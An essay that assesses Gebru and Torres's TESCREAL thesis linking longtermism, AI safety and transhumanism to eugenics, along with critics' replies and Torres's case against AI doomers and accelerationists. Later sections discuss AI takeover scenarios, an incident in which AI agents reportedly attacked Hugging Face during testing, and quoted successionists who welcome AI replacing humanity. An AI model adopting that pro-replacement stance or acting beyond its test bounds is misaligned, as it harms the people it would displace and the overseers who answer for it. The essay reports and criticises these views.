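Torres thinks the movements behind longtermism and AI safety descend from eugenics, as well as resembling a religion. Torres and Timnit Gebru made the case for this descent in *The TESCREAL bundle*, published in the journal First Monday in April 2024. The article is mainly about the companies trying to build AGI. Gebru and Torres argue that much of the moral motive behind these companies comes from seven movements rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century.

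### The seven movements

Besides transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the acronym TESCREAL covers four less familiar movements:

- Extropians are libertarian transhumanists who expect intelligence, order and lifespans to grow without limit, thanks to technology and free markets.
- Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to surpass us, after which the world will change too fast for us to understand.
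- Cosmists want our descendants to merge with machines, spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
- Rationalists belong to a community, centred on the blog LessWrong, that tries to improve its members' reasoning and worries a great deal about AI.

Gebru and Torres treat all seven as one bundle because they share origins, people and a goal. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a popular guide to the article, lays out the history. In 1988 Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute, the first organised group of modern transhumanists. Mark Plus, an Extropian, coined the term "singularitarian" in 1991. Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and his estimates of how many people might live in the future became a foundation of longtermism. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another Extropian, founded a singularitarian institute in 2000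 and LessWrong in 2009.

The movements share some leading figures, but fewer than Globaia's description of "largely the same people wearing different hats" suggests. The guide's short lists of leading figures contain 18 names, and 13 of them appear under only one movement. Max More, William MacAskill and Toby Ord each appear under two, and only Bostrom and Yudkowsky appear under more than two. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel is the only cosmist listed, and he appears under no other movement.

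Torres describes the common goal as a posthuman civilisation in space, with superintelligent AI as the quickest way to get there. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Truthdig, 2023), Torres argues that we can understand the quarrel between AI's boosters and doomers only if we know their common origins. Rationalism and effective altruism fit the description worst because they are communities with a method, which someone can use to compare malaria charities by cost per life saved, for example, without having an opinion about posthumans.

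### What the bundle explains

Torres told Sirius that the bundle explains the race to AGI, though not AI research in general, and that profit is the other main cause. The best evidence for the bundle's influence comes from the companies' early years. When DeepMind started in 2010, hardly anyone expected to make money from AGI soon. By Torres's account, its co-founder Demis Hassabis had been to many transhumanist conferences. Another co-founder, Shane Legg, received $100,000 from the Canadian branch of Yudkowsky's institute after finishing his doctorate. Religion News Service reports that Sam Altman has said Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI.

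These facts show that people in the bundle helped start the race and passed on a belief about superintelligence, but not that they passed on eugenics.

The ambition to build AGI is also older than the bundle. The 1955 workshop proposal that gave the field of artificial intelligence its name already set the goal of building machines that could do the most advanced kinds of human thinking. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that the term "AGI" caught on among researchers who were frustrated with projects such as the chess computer Deep Blue. They thought the field had settled for single tasks and wanted to return to its original goal.

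Both accounts can be true, because transhumanists helped to revive an ambition that computer scientists already had. Legg suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a 2007 book, and Goertzel, who co-edited it, hoped for "transhuman AGI". The philosopher Seth Lazar similarly complains that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and leaves out other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which doesn't answer the complaint about history.

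### From Galton to Huxley

The genealogy starts with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who argued in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that people inherit their abilities and that "judicious marriages" over several generations could produce a highly gifted race. He coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. His followers wanted people they considered fit to have more children ("positive eugenics") and people they considered unfit to have fewer or none ("negative eugenics"). California sterilised people by force from 1909 to 1979, under a programme that Nazi Germany used as a model.

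Many eugenicists were utopians. Galton wrote a novel about a society in which people had to pass mental and physical tests before having children. The period is well documented, and none of the movements' defenders disputes the record.

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises an article by Gebru and Torres that distinguishes two waves of eugenics. Criticism of the older programmes grew during the 1970s, and a second wave then formed around new genetic technologies. Its supporters wanted individuals and parents, rather than governments, to choose how to improve people. Transhumanists openly say they want to make people more intelligent and longer-lived, which is good evidence that they share an aim with the earlier eugenicists. Whether sharing that aim makes someone a eugenicist depends on what was wrong with eugenics.

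The strongest link between the two waves is Julian Huxley, the British biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay. He wrote there that the human species could transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity". He was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, so he had not given up eugenics when he wrote the essay. Riskin (2026), in *Eugenics and the Modern Synthesis, Part II*, says that Huxley personified the conjunction of genetics, eugenics and the "modern synthesis", the theory that combined Darwin's ideas with genetics. An article from the University of Fribourg, part of a series on the TESCREAL movements, also cites his support for eugenics after the war.

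We know less about what later transhumanists took from Huxley. The Extropy Institute was founded thirty-one years after his essay. Bostrom names Huxley in his history of transhumanism, so Bostrom at least accepts him as a forerunner. But transhumanists can adopt Huxley's word "transhumanism" and his hopes for humanity without adopting his opinions about who should have children.

Huxley was also the first director of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, and he helped to found the World Wildlife Fund. In *The eugenicist of UNESCO*, Bernhardt-Radu (2024) asks why he thought eugenics could bring about a more harmonious world. After the Second World War, prominent geneticists such as Curt Stern and Theodosius Dobzhansky defended some forms of eugenics, as did a number of bioethicists. A historian could therefore use the same method to trace medical genetics, bioethics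 and wildlife conservation back to eugenicists, but few people would infer that wildlife conservation is a eugenic project. The genealogy can show where to look for old prejudices, but Gebru and Torres need separate evidence that the prejudices survive.

### From transhumanism to the rest of the bundle

Even if transhumanism descends from eugenics, critics still have to link each of the other movements to transhumanism, and some of these links are much stronger than others.

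| Movement | Main evidence of a link to transhumanism | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Extropianism | It was the first organised form of modern transhumanism | Very strong |
| Singularitarianism | An Extropian coined the name, and many believers expect people to merge with machines | Strong |
| Cosmism | Goertzel's 2010 manifesto calls for merging with technology and uploading minds | Strong for the ideas, but there is little sign of a movement |
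| Rationalism | Yudkowsky, its founder, was an Extropian | Strong for the founder, weak for the members |
| Longtermism | Bostrom, a leading transhumanist, supplied its largest population estimates | Moderate |
| Effective altruism | Some of its leaders turned to the far future after it had begun with global poverty | Weak |

There are good grounds for also tracing longtermism to Henry Sidgwick, who condemned universal childlessness in 1874, nine years before Galton coined the word "eugenics". Greaves and MacAskill can also argue for longtermism without appealing to posthumans. Effective altruists can trace their movement to Peter Singer's drowning child argument, which has nothing to do with improving the human stock.

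### Whether the old attitudes survive

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, states that racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI". It adds that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups.

The most damaging evidence comes from the Extropians' email list. Torres uncovered messages from 1996 in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence and members worried that the press would brand them "neo-eugenics, racist, neo-nazi". Bostrom apologised in 2023 for a racist message he had sent to the list in the 1990s. Gebru and Torres also quote Carla Zoe Cremer, a former effective altruist, on an internal system for scoring people. By her account, candidates could earn points only for an IQ above 120 and would lose points for an average IQ of 100.

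This evidence damages the people involved, but it doesn't show that such attitudes are widespread. Showing that would require a survey comparing people who work on AGI with, for instance, other engineers or academics. The scoring system is evidence that some effective altruists put far too much weight on IQ, but it doesn't show that they thought intelligence was inherited or wanted clever people to have more children. The problem may also extend well beyond the bundle. Scientific American's *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of ‘Race Science’* makes its accusation against the technology industry in general.

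Biased training text could also explain the harmful systems that critics attribute to these attitudes. A model that learns from such text will probably reproduce the bias whatever its makers believe. Prejudiced makers might be slower to notice or care, which would make the two explanations hard to separate.

Some people within these movements accept part of this claim. *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it "indisputable" that one can tie the effort to avoid existential risks to racist or eugenic precedents. It says people should worry when a largely white, Western and male group discusses how to fix everything. The post treats this history as a reason for longtermists to be careful, but not to give up.

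### State coercion and private choice

Transhumanists usually reply that eugenics was evil because governments sterilised people against their will, whereas transhumanists want everyone to decide for themselves. The difference is important, since a couple who screen their embryos for a fatal childhood disease are making their own choice, unlike the people California sterilised by force.

Coercion can't be all that was wrong with eugenics, because the judicious marriages Galton advocated were voluntary. Positive eugenics also treated some families' children as worth more than others'. A modern enthusiast who wants clever couples to have more babies does the same without forcing anyone. And if most rich parents chose to buy extra intelligence for their children, other parents might feel pressure to do the same. The Fribourg article raises the questions of who would decide what counts as an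 improvement and who would benefit from it.

When Sirius asked about changing inherited genes to prevent horrific diseases, Torres said it could be permissible under certain circumstances, though they worry that it would lead to enhancement, where somebody has to choose the criteria for a better person. That position is reasonable, but it implies that calling something eugenics doesn't settle whether it is wrong. A critic still has to show that it coerces people, ranks them or leaves the poor behind. Some plans for genetic enhancement may well do one of these things, but buying bednets and trying to stop AI from killing everyone do not.

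### Brennan's rebuttal

The fullest published reply is Brennan's essay *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, in the magazine *Asterisk* (2024). Brennan grants that the concept is useful for pointing out shared assumptions that an outsider may miss. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that intelligences descended from us should spread among the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech.

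Brennan objects that Torres treats the assumptions behind a conversation as beliefs that everyone in it holds. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism or Extropianism, so attributing those views to the whole group is misleading even though some members hold them. This is a good objection, and the table above supports it.

Brennan's essay also defends the movements' notorious thought experiments. Yudkowsky once argued that torturing one person would be better than letting an unimaginably large number of people get dust specks in their eyes. Brennan replies that moral philosophers of every kind discuss repugnant cases, because extreme examples show where our principles and intuitions conflict. Nobody could face the dust-speck choice in practice, and 80,000 Hours, the careers charity, consistently advises people not to take harmful jobs.

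Brennan admits that this defence has a weakness. Academic ethicists mostly ignore their own conclusions outside the classroom, whereas Rationalists and effective altruists act on some of theirs, "and there, of course, comes the danger". Members call refusing to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion "getting off the crazy train". According to Brennan, nobody can give a principle for where to get off, and people become uncomfortable when asked. So critics have grounds for unease, even if hardly anyone in these movements has done anything terrible.

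Brennan also thinks Torres makes ordinary behaviour sound sinister. Torres frowns on things every social movement does, such as raising money, talking to governments, and advising people on how to deal with journalists. Brennan condemns the death threats Torres has received. But if one person in ten thousand thinks threats are acceptable, any critic will receive some, and Brennan says it would be unfair to blame the other 9,999.

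Torres has called for us "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation", and elsewhere for an end to economic growth. Brennan responds that about half of all children used to die before they were 15, that growth is the only known way to end poverty, and that premature babies depend on machines. In Brennan's view, Torres is also a utopian and disagrees with the bundle only about what utopia should look like.

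These are serious problems for Torres's politics as stated in those passages. But Brennan goes too far in calling those politics a complete rejection of technological progress, since Torres would allow gene editing against disease. Brennan's essay also doesn't discuss eugenics, so it rebuts the article's bundling of the movements but not its main historical claim, that they descend from eugenics.

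### The charge of conspiracy thinking

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh criticize the TESCREAL concept from the left. Hughes, a democratic socialist and transhumanist, directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Sennesh is a researcher at Vanderbilt University. In their essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", they argue that the concept is a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets.

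The movements do hold conflicting tenets. Extropians wanted free individuals and markets to steer the future and thought pessimism was self-fulfilling. Those beliefs are hard to reconcile with the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom has considered or the ban on AI training that Yudkowsky wants. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says he has never met a cosmist.

Calling the argument a conspiracy theory is less fair, because a conspiracy needs a secret plan, and Gebru and Torres rely mainly on published books, public grants and people's own accounts of their influences. Torres comes closest to alleging secrecy in the interview with Sirius, where they say that longtermists avoid mentioning their actual goals in public because the goals would be bad publicity. But choosing tactful words isn't conspiring, and Greaves and MacAskill published their most startling conclusions under their own names.

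Sirius raised the problem of transhumanists' diversity with Torres. He had edited a transhumanist magazine, and when he told its backers that he was a leftist with a libertarian streak, one said he was the same and another wasn't sure about the libertarian streak. Torres agreed that transhumanists vary widely, and that some oppose libertarianism and some are Mormons. Torres said the concept is meant to "gesture at the worst aspects" of the movements, and thinks those aspects have become the most influential. Torres considers Hughes's influence minor compared with Bostrom's.

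This answer keeps the claim about influence but gives up the claim that the movements form a bundle. If "TESCREAL" means the worst parts of seven movements, it doesn't describe what an ordinary member believes. Mindplex's *Against Contractionism*, written in reply to the interview, objects that the label attributes the worst views of anyone in the bundle to everyone in it.

Torres's better defence is that others have noticed a similar outlook. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff writes about "the mindset" of technology billionaires who expect to upload their minds and spread through space, and the right-wing writer Richard Hanania calls much the same people the "tech right". This is some evidence that rich men in Silicon Valley share a worldview, but neither phrase would naturally cover an effective altruist who gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities.

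*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies by applying the genealogical method to the critics themselves. It claims that talk of TESCREAL millenarianism echoes early and mid-twentieth-century Christian arguments about determinism and the end of the world. If this is true, the resemblance discredits the critics no more than a historical link to Galton discredits the longtermists.

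### How writers have used the term since 2025

Some scholars now take the account as established. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper about anti-Blackness, applies it to the AI safety movement. Following the theorist Sylvia Wynter, the paper argues that the bundle promises to liberate all of humanity while its idea of the human leaves out Black and other marginalised people. It also claims that the threat of apocalypse spurs members of the bundle to build AGI before anyone else does. That describes some founders of AI companies well, but not the people who want nobody to build AGI.

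*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, considers these movements separately rather than as a bundle. It identifies a doctrine that technology is better than every other way of solving problems, and treats transhumanism and effective accelerationism as separate expressions of that doctrine. It says that longtermism can either support the doctrine, by making AGI seem necessary for humanity's future, or supply reasons to criticise it. This approach is more precise than the bundle because it allows for the same idea to lead people to opposite views.

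Torres's entry on TESCREAL for the *Oxford Research Encyclopedia*, still forthcoming in May 2026, connects the bundle to all the leading AI companies. Torres told Religion News Service that Anthropic is "essentially an EA company". In 2025, Hughes and Sennesh were still contesting the acronym on the Bungacast podcast episode *Are we living in fast times*, where they also discussed what a better futurism than the "bourgeois" kind might be.

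Other writers have used the term TESCREAL more loosely. *Professional Philosophy in the Age of Neoreaction*, an academic's blog post, describes it as "neoreaction that leans analytic", referring to a movement against democracy. Neşe Devenot has used the acronym for financial and technology elites who promote psychedelic drugs as treatments. Readers can learn very little about anti-democrats, drug investors or a democratic socialist like Hughes from a label that covers them all.

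### Testing a machine that has no defined task

Gebru and Torres end with advice that doesn't depend on this history. They urge researchers to work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of trying to build a system that supposedly knows everything.

To test a product, engineers decide what it should do and under what conditions, then check whether it does. Suppose a program has to find broken wrists in X-rays. If it makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen X-rays, its makers can be about 95% confident that it errs less than once in 1,000 cases. That holds only if the test X-rays resemble the ones hospitals will give it. Nobody knows what a representative sample would look like for a machine that is supposed to do anything.

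Gebru and Torres give the example of Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise academic papers and solve mathematical problems. Users got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects including crushed glass and antisemitism, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days.

At least one writer on AI safety accepts the engineering point. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, says that engineers of reliable products know exactly what the product should do in every situation they care about. The post then gives the example of telling an AGI to found and run an innovative company, as Jeff Bezos did, which is a task nobody could specify that completely.

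Defenders of general-purpose systems might answer that an ordinary computer has no defined purpose either. But the comparison supports Gebru and Torres, because a computer chip's makers can specify what it should do with each instruction, whatever program it is running, while nobody can specify what a language model should do with each sentence.

Defining the task isn't enough to make a system safe, though. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* discusses a tool from the health software company Epic that was built only to predict which patients would develop sepsis. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but did far worse in hospitals. A narrow task makes it easier to find out whether a system works, but the task itself can be harmful, as it would be for a system that designs poisons.

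General-purpose models are now widely used, and the same one may translate a letter, write a program and answer a medical question. Following the advice to abandon them would mean losing much more useful work now than when Galactica appeared. Organisations can still follow part of the advice by restricting what they use a model for. A hospital that wants a general model only to summarise discharge letters can test it on discharge letters and forbid staff any other use. This protects that hospital's patients but doesn't affect what other people do with the same model.

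For those other uses, companies test for particular dangers, such as help with making weapons or breaking into computers. These tests can reveal a danger but can't rule out others. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the test caused harm its designers had not planned for.

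## Torres's case against both AI doomers and accelerationists

Torres thinks that AI doomers, who want to stop AI companies, and accelerationists, who want to hurry them, disagree only about when and how to build artificial superintelligence. On this account, both camps hope for a posthuman future in which *Homo sapiens* has disappeared or no longer matters, and the doomers just want to make sure it arrives. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), Torres makes this case mainly against technology leaders. Torres also makes it against Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in an October 2025 review in Truthdig.

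The history of the TESCREAL movements can't settle this, because people with the same intellectual ancestors may want different things. Torres needs evidence about what each side wants now. The argument goes like this:

1. Leading figures in both camps count posthuman successors as part of humanity.
2. So when they say they want to prevent human extinction, they would be satisfied if the successors survived and *Homo sapiens* didn't.
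3. If nobody can control ASI, it will kill everyone.
4. If somebody can control it, they will use it to create successors, who will replace us.
5. ASI therefore ends our species either way, and nobody should ever build it.

### What counts as humanity

Torres calls a definition of humanity "narrow" if it covers only *Homo sapiens* and "broad" if it also covers successors. Bostrom, Greaves and MacAskill use broad definitions. Torres combines both kinds of definition with a minimal definition of extinction, on which humanity has gone extinct if it once existed and no longer does.

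Under Bostrom's definition of humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", humanity would, oddly, survive even if an ASI killed everyone, because the ASI itself would count. Greaves and MacAskill's definition is stricter, since their successors must be our descendants and have at least comparable moral status. A machine that felt nothing presumably wouldn't qualify, but one with a rich inner life might. If that machine killed eight billion people, Torres says, the event would be "more like genocide than omnicide".

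Torres calls the broad definition a linguistic trick. This is unfair to Greaves and MacAskill, who state the definition openly in their paper and have a respectable reason for using it. Few people would regard it as a catastrophe if ordinary evolution turned our descendants into a different species over a million years, with every generation raising the next in the usual way. Yet under the narrow definition, humanity would have gone extinct.

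General readers get less warning that the long future may not belong to people like them. Toby Ord promises that "trillions of years lie ahead of us", but The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* questions the word "us". It argues that bodies that need oxygen, water and food can't reach other galaxies, so whoever enjoys most of that future won't be much like Ord's readers. Torres is right that two people can agree we should avoid human extinction and still want incompatible things, since one may want to preserve *Homo sapiens* while the other is working to replace it. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, makes the same point about judging which futures are best.

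The disagreement is about values as well as words. According to *‘Humanity’*, a philosophical paper on the term, what we mean by humanity depends on what we value about humans. Someone who values reason and kindness can think that a machine might carry on those qualities, while someone who loves human beings in particular, as a parent loves a particular child, won't accept a substitute, even a better one.

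### Terminal and final extinction

Torres wrote in Salon (2023) that humanity could undergo at least six types of extinction. The argument about AI depends mostly on two of them: terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out forever, and final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. The table applies this distinction to ASI as Torres sees it.

| | *Homo sapiens* | Successors | Kind of extinction |
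|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled ASI | Dies out | None, unless the ASI itself counts | Terminal, and probably final |
| Controlled ASI | Dies out | Flourish | Terminal only |
| No ASI | Survives this danger | None from ASI | Neither |

Someone who cares only about preventing final extinction should want a controlled ASI, but someone who cares about preserving *Homo sapiens* should want no ASI at all, if the table is right.

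Torres and the doomers agree about uncontrolled ASI, and the definitions hardly matter on this point. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone on Earth will die. Readers who take this warning literally are not misled, whatever Yudkowsky and Soares hope might succeed us in a better future.

The dispute is about controlled ASI. Such a system does what its controllers want, so our species would die out only if they wanted to replace it, or if the successors they created displaced it. Torres therefore has to show what the people who might control ASI would do.

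### What Yudkowsky and Soares want

Torres complains that reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* missed what the book leaves out. By Torres's account, the title means that everyone will die if anyone builds artificial superintelligence in the near future, and Yudkowsky and Soares want to build it as quickly as possible once they know how to control it. Torres's main evidence comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI wrote that "failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday would be tragic" and that it wants humanity to build them, "but only once we know how to do so safely".

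Torres quotes this accurately. MIRI put the statement in a footnote to the heading "The Objective: Shut it Down", and under that heading it calls on major powers to stop frontier AI development worldwide. Someone who wants ASI "someday" could be willing to wait generations, so the footnote doesn't support Torres's claim that Yudkowsky and Soares want it "ASAP".

Yudkowsky and Soares have also been open about the condition in their title. In Time in 2023, Yudkowsky predicted that everyone would die if somebody built a superhuman AI "under anything remotely like the current circumstances". Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that building it "anytime soon", with anything like modern methods, would be a death sentence.

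Torres has a better complaint about motives. In its strategy, MIRI promises "the full unvarnished message" but also proposes a short book for the general public and a separate online reference for the nuance the book would have to omit. Simplifying a technical argument is reasonable, but people asked to support a worldwide ban might want to know that its advocates would consider a permanent ban a tragedy.

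Torres also relies on things Yudkowsky has said in long, unscripted conversations. One was a discussion of more than four hours with the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, published as MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), which included species succession and consciousness in AI systems. Yudkowsky told Wolfram that he isn't "concerned about being replaced by a better organism" but is concerned that "the organism won't be better". This shows that he doesn't object to replacement as such, but he could still object to how it is brought about, since a person can be happy for a different kind of being to inherit the world and still object to murder.

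Yudkowsky went further in a January 2025 interview for The Trajectory, *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, with Daniel Faggella, a market researcher who wants AI to succeed humanity. Torres quotes him as saying he "would ultimately make that trade-off" if sacrificing every human life were the only way to create godlike superintelligences who cared about one another and had fun, and if it were certain to work. Torres published the remark without qualification in July 2025, but added in the October review that Yudkowsky insists this isn't "the trade-off we are faced with".

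The qualification matters because accepting a trade-off in a hypothetical case is different from planning to make it. Yudkowsky thinks nobody has a reliable way to make such beings, and he spends his time trying to stop the companies that might produce unreliable ones. But his answer reveals what he values. The people he would sacrifice haven't agreed to it, and someone who thought killing innocent people was always wrong would have refused even in the hypothetical case. If Yudkowsky became convinced that a method was reliable and that there was no other way, he would have a reason to use it.

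In 2023, after appearing on the cryptocurrency show Bankless, Yudkowsky answered a question about what the distant future would look like if humanity survived. According to the *Transcript*, he described "beings of light" living in a computing fabric powered by the Sun, "if we haven't taken the sun apart yet". He said there would perhaps be enough sentiment to "clear all the humans off the Earth" and leave it as a park.

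Torres takes this as a callous proposal to eliminate us. In context, the alternative to a park seems to be breaking up the planet for materials. Yudkowsky was also talking about how to preserve the planet, since, according to a correction to the *Transcript*, he added "so that the earth is still a park after". He doesn't say that anyone would kill the people who leave, and they may be the ones who have turned into beings of light. Even so, he was describing a happy future in which nobody lives on Earth, and he said this "was always the point" for everyone who had been in the field a long time.

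A less famous passage from the same conversation supports Torres's case better. Yudkowsky sees the case for letting people now alive choose eternal youth without improving their brains. But he has "basic moral questions" about whether people should have ordinary children if they could have transhuman ones, and compares having ordinary children to deliberately having "a very crippled child". If this view prevailed, *Homo sapiens* would dwindle without anyone having to be forced to do anything. No new members would be born, and the species would consist only of ageless people who had declined the upgrades.

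Yudkowsky therefore fits Torres's thesis fairly well. He hopes for a posthuman future and would not much mind the end of *Homo sapiens* if its successors were good. There is less evidence about Soares. He and Yudkowsky write that humanity shouldn't "go extinct and be replaced by something bleak", which leaves open whether they would object to a good replacement.

The thesis fits AI safety as a whole much less well. Torres took the phrase "digital eugenics" from the physicist Max Tegmark, who used it in a talk called "Why we should build tool AI, not AGI". Tegmark is one of the best-known people warning that AI could wipe us out. Stephen Casper wants a pause because he fears what companies would do with very powerful AI, and that position doesn't require hoping for posthumans either. The Trajectory also interviewed Andrea Miotti, who campaigns against superintelligence, for an episode called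 "A Human-First AI Future". Torres cites no survey of what people in AI safety want, and Yudkowsky's remark about the field's veterans is no substitute for one.

### What accelerationists want

Some accelerationists openly want AI to replace us, so Torres should have an easier case against them. But people use the word for several incompatible ideas. *The no-human future* (2026), an Aeon essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê, traces accelerationism to Nick Land, who taught philosophy at Warwick in the 1990s. (White supremacists who hope to start a race war also call themselves accelerationists, but they have nothing to do with this argument.)

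Lê calls Land's work an "ecstatic philosophy of human extinction". Land wanted people to stop thinking that the universe revolves around them. In the late 1980s he expected a revolt against capitalism to bring this about. By 1993 he had begun to think that capitalism would do it better, by producing a superintelligence that made human intelligence look limited and temporary. In his mid-1990s essay "Meltdown", he announced that nothing human would make it out of the near future. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) concludes that Land embraces the question of extinction rather than avoiding it.

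Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) takes almost the opposite view. Andreessen writes that the machinery of technology and capitalism "may be the most pro-human thing there is" and that it "serves us". If he means this, he expects humans to survive and benefit from it. Lê thinks people like Andreessen have misunderstood Land.

However, Andreessen listed effective accelerationist writers among his "patron saints", according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded that movement, wrote that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and he wants to develop advanced AI as fast as possible even if that harms humanity. Andreessen may admire Verdon without agreeing with him, but his pro-human machine would be easier to believe in if he had said where they differ.

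Peter Thiel's hesitation over whether humanity should survive is weaker evidence that he wants humans replaced than the attention it received would suggest. After discussing people who see AI as a way to create a successor species, the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel stumbled, said there were many questions implicit in this, and finally answered "Yes". He added that he wants people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. When uploading came up, he said he would rather have his body than a computer program that simulates him. Torres accepts that Thiel doesn't appear to favour replacing people with separate AI systems. The introduction to a Jacobin interview with Torres, *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally*, makes a less careful claim, giving Thiel and Elon Musk as examples of people who welcome digital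 replacements. In 2015 Musk argued against such replacement, and the Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for it.

The "successionists", who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir, fit Torres's description best. Faggella has held invitation-only meetings for them, in San Francisco in June 2025 and in New York that September. He wants a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it govern in their place. Vox found employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at the New York meeting. A biologist there hoped to merge people with AI and expected only a select group to make it through. A researcher from a major AI company said that "on the cosmic level" he was okay with nobody surviving, because AI had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on.

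Torres infers that pro-extinctionism is now close to the mainstream in Silicon Valley. Jaron Lanier, the virtual-reality pioneer, lends this some support. He says he meets many people in AI who think it would be good to wipe out people. Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that David A. Price calls such people "cheerful apocalyptics" in a Wall Street Journal essay. But meetings for believers can't show how common a belief is, and not everyone who attended agreed. Brad Carson, a former congressman, went to one in New York to argue that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

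*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a critical post on LessWrong, suggests why successionism appeals to people who build AI. They want to believe they are doing good but know their work may be dangerous. Successionism resolves this conflict by treating an AI takeover as a good outcome. The post says this response is less common than telling oneself that the risk is low or that the good guys should build the technology first. This explanation doesn't prove successionism wrong, but it gives engineers who find the idea attractive a reason to check whether their job has biased them. The post also shows that at least some people on LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded, reject the goal Torres attributes to them.

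Torres calls all these people pro-extinctionists, but their attitudes differ. The philosopher Derek Shiller wants replacement. He argues that resources are finite and that we could one day put them to better use on artificial creatures than on people, in which case we should "engineer our extinction". The researcher who was okay with replacement merely accepts it. Thiel wants people to be free to transform themselves, and presumably so does Sam Altman, who has signed up to have his brain preserved for uploading. The label fits Shiller, at least if humanity means *Homo sapiens*, but people who want new bodies for themselves needn't want humanity to end. *The penalty of Adams* (Ćirković, 2026), a review of two books critical of such ideas, objects to a "false symmetry" between transhumanism and antihumanism.

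"Digital eugenics" has the same problem, because Torres uses it both for uploading one's own mind and for replacing people with separate AIs. The term fits Yudkowsky's remark about children, since eugenicists also judged which children people ought to have, but it is an odd name for Altman's hope of uploading his own brain.

### Whether ordinary people could carry on

Wanting posthumans to exist doesn't require wanting humans to disappear. A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, another LessWrong post, would love to have an engineered forest where the trees grow handholds and the bears never attack, but wouldn't want it to replace all other forests.

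There would be plenty of room for both digital minds and ordinary people. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a civilisation of digital minds could use all the rest, leave Earth to ordinary people and lose almost nothing. If the digital minds were willing to preserve Earth as a park out of sentiment, they could also preserve it as a home for people. Only a strict maximiser would still want Earth's resources. On Shiller's reasoning, if a digital mind needed a tenth of the resources a human needs for an equally good life, every human would be taking the place of ten digital minds, however much room there was elsewhere.

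Personal freedom might not be enough to preserve the species, though, because people's separate choices could lead to an extinction that none of them chose. Suppose nine out of ten people in each generation choose posthuman children, and the others have just enough ordinary children to replace themselves. The human population would fall from eight billion to 80,000 in five generations and 8,000 in six, which is below some estimates of the minimum for survival. Communities that rejected the technology might last much longer. If their couples had three children each and a fifth of those children left, each generation would still be 20% larger than the one before.

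Such communities would depend on the goodwill of far more powerful neighbours, and Torres has good reason to worry about that. Torres expects successors to sideline and disempower us before we disappear, and people without power can't enforce a promise to leave them alone. This danger is serious, but it is political and might be avoided, so it doesn't show that controlled ASI would inevitably lead to extinction, which Torres's argument requires.

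### Torres's own view of a gentle ending

Torres is an equivalence theorist, though a qualified one, and so sees nothing bad in humanity ending if everyone freely chose to be childless. Everyone might instead freely choose to have posthuman children, with the last ordinary people dying of old age among descendants who love them. In both cases, nobody dies early or acts under pressure, and the only difference is that posthumans remain in the second. If an empty world is no worse than ours, it is hard to see how adding happy successors could make it worse. Torres's accusation that Yudkowsky and Soares don't care "whether our species goes extinct" is also awkward, because an equivalence theorist doesn't care about that in itself either, only about how it happens.

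Torres can still object to how humanity's replacement is likely to happen. Eight billion people haven't agreed to be replaced, and the biologist in New York expected most of them to be left behind. The successors might be miserable or treat other creatures badly. People who choose to upload themselves might be making a fatal mistake. Torres quotes the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who calls uploading "a very technologically sophisticated" form of suicide. If he is right, a company that sold uploading as immortality would be killing its customers, and an equivalence theorist could condemn that.

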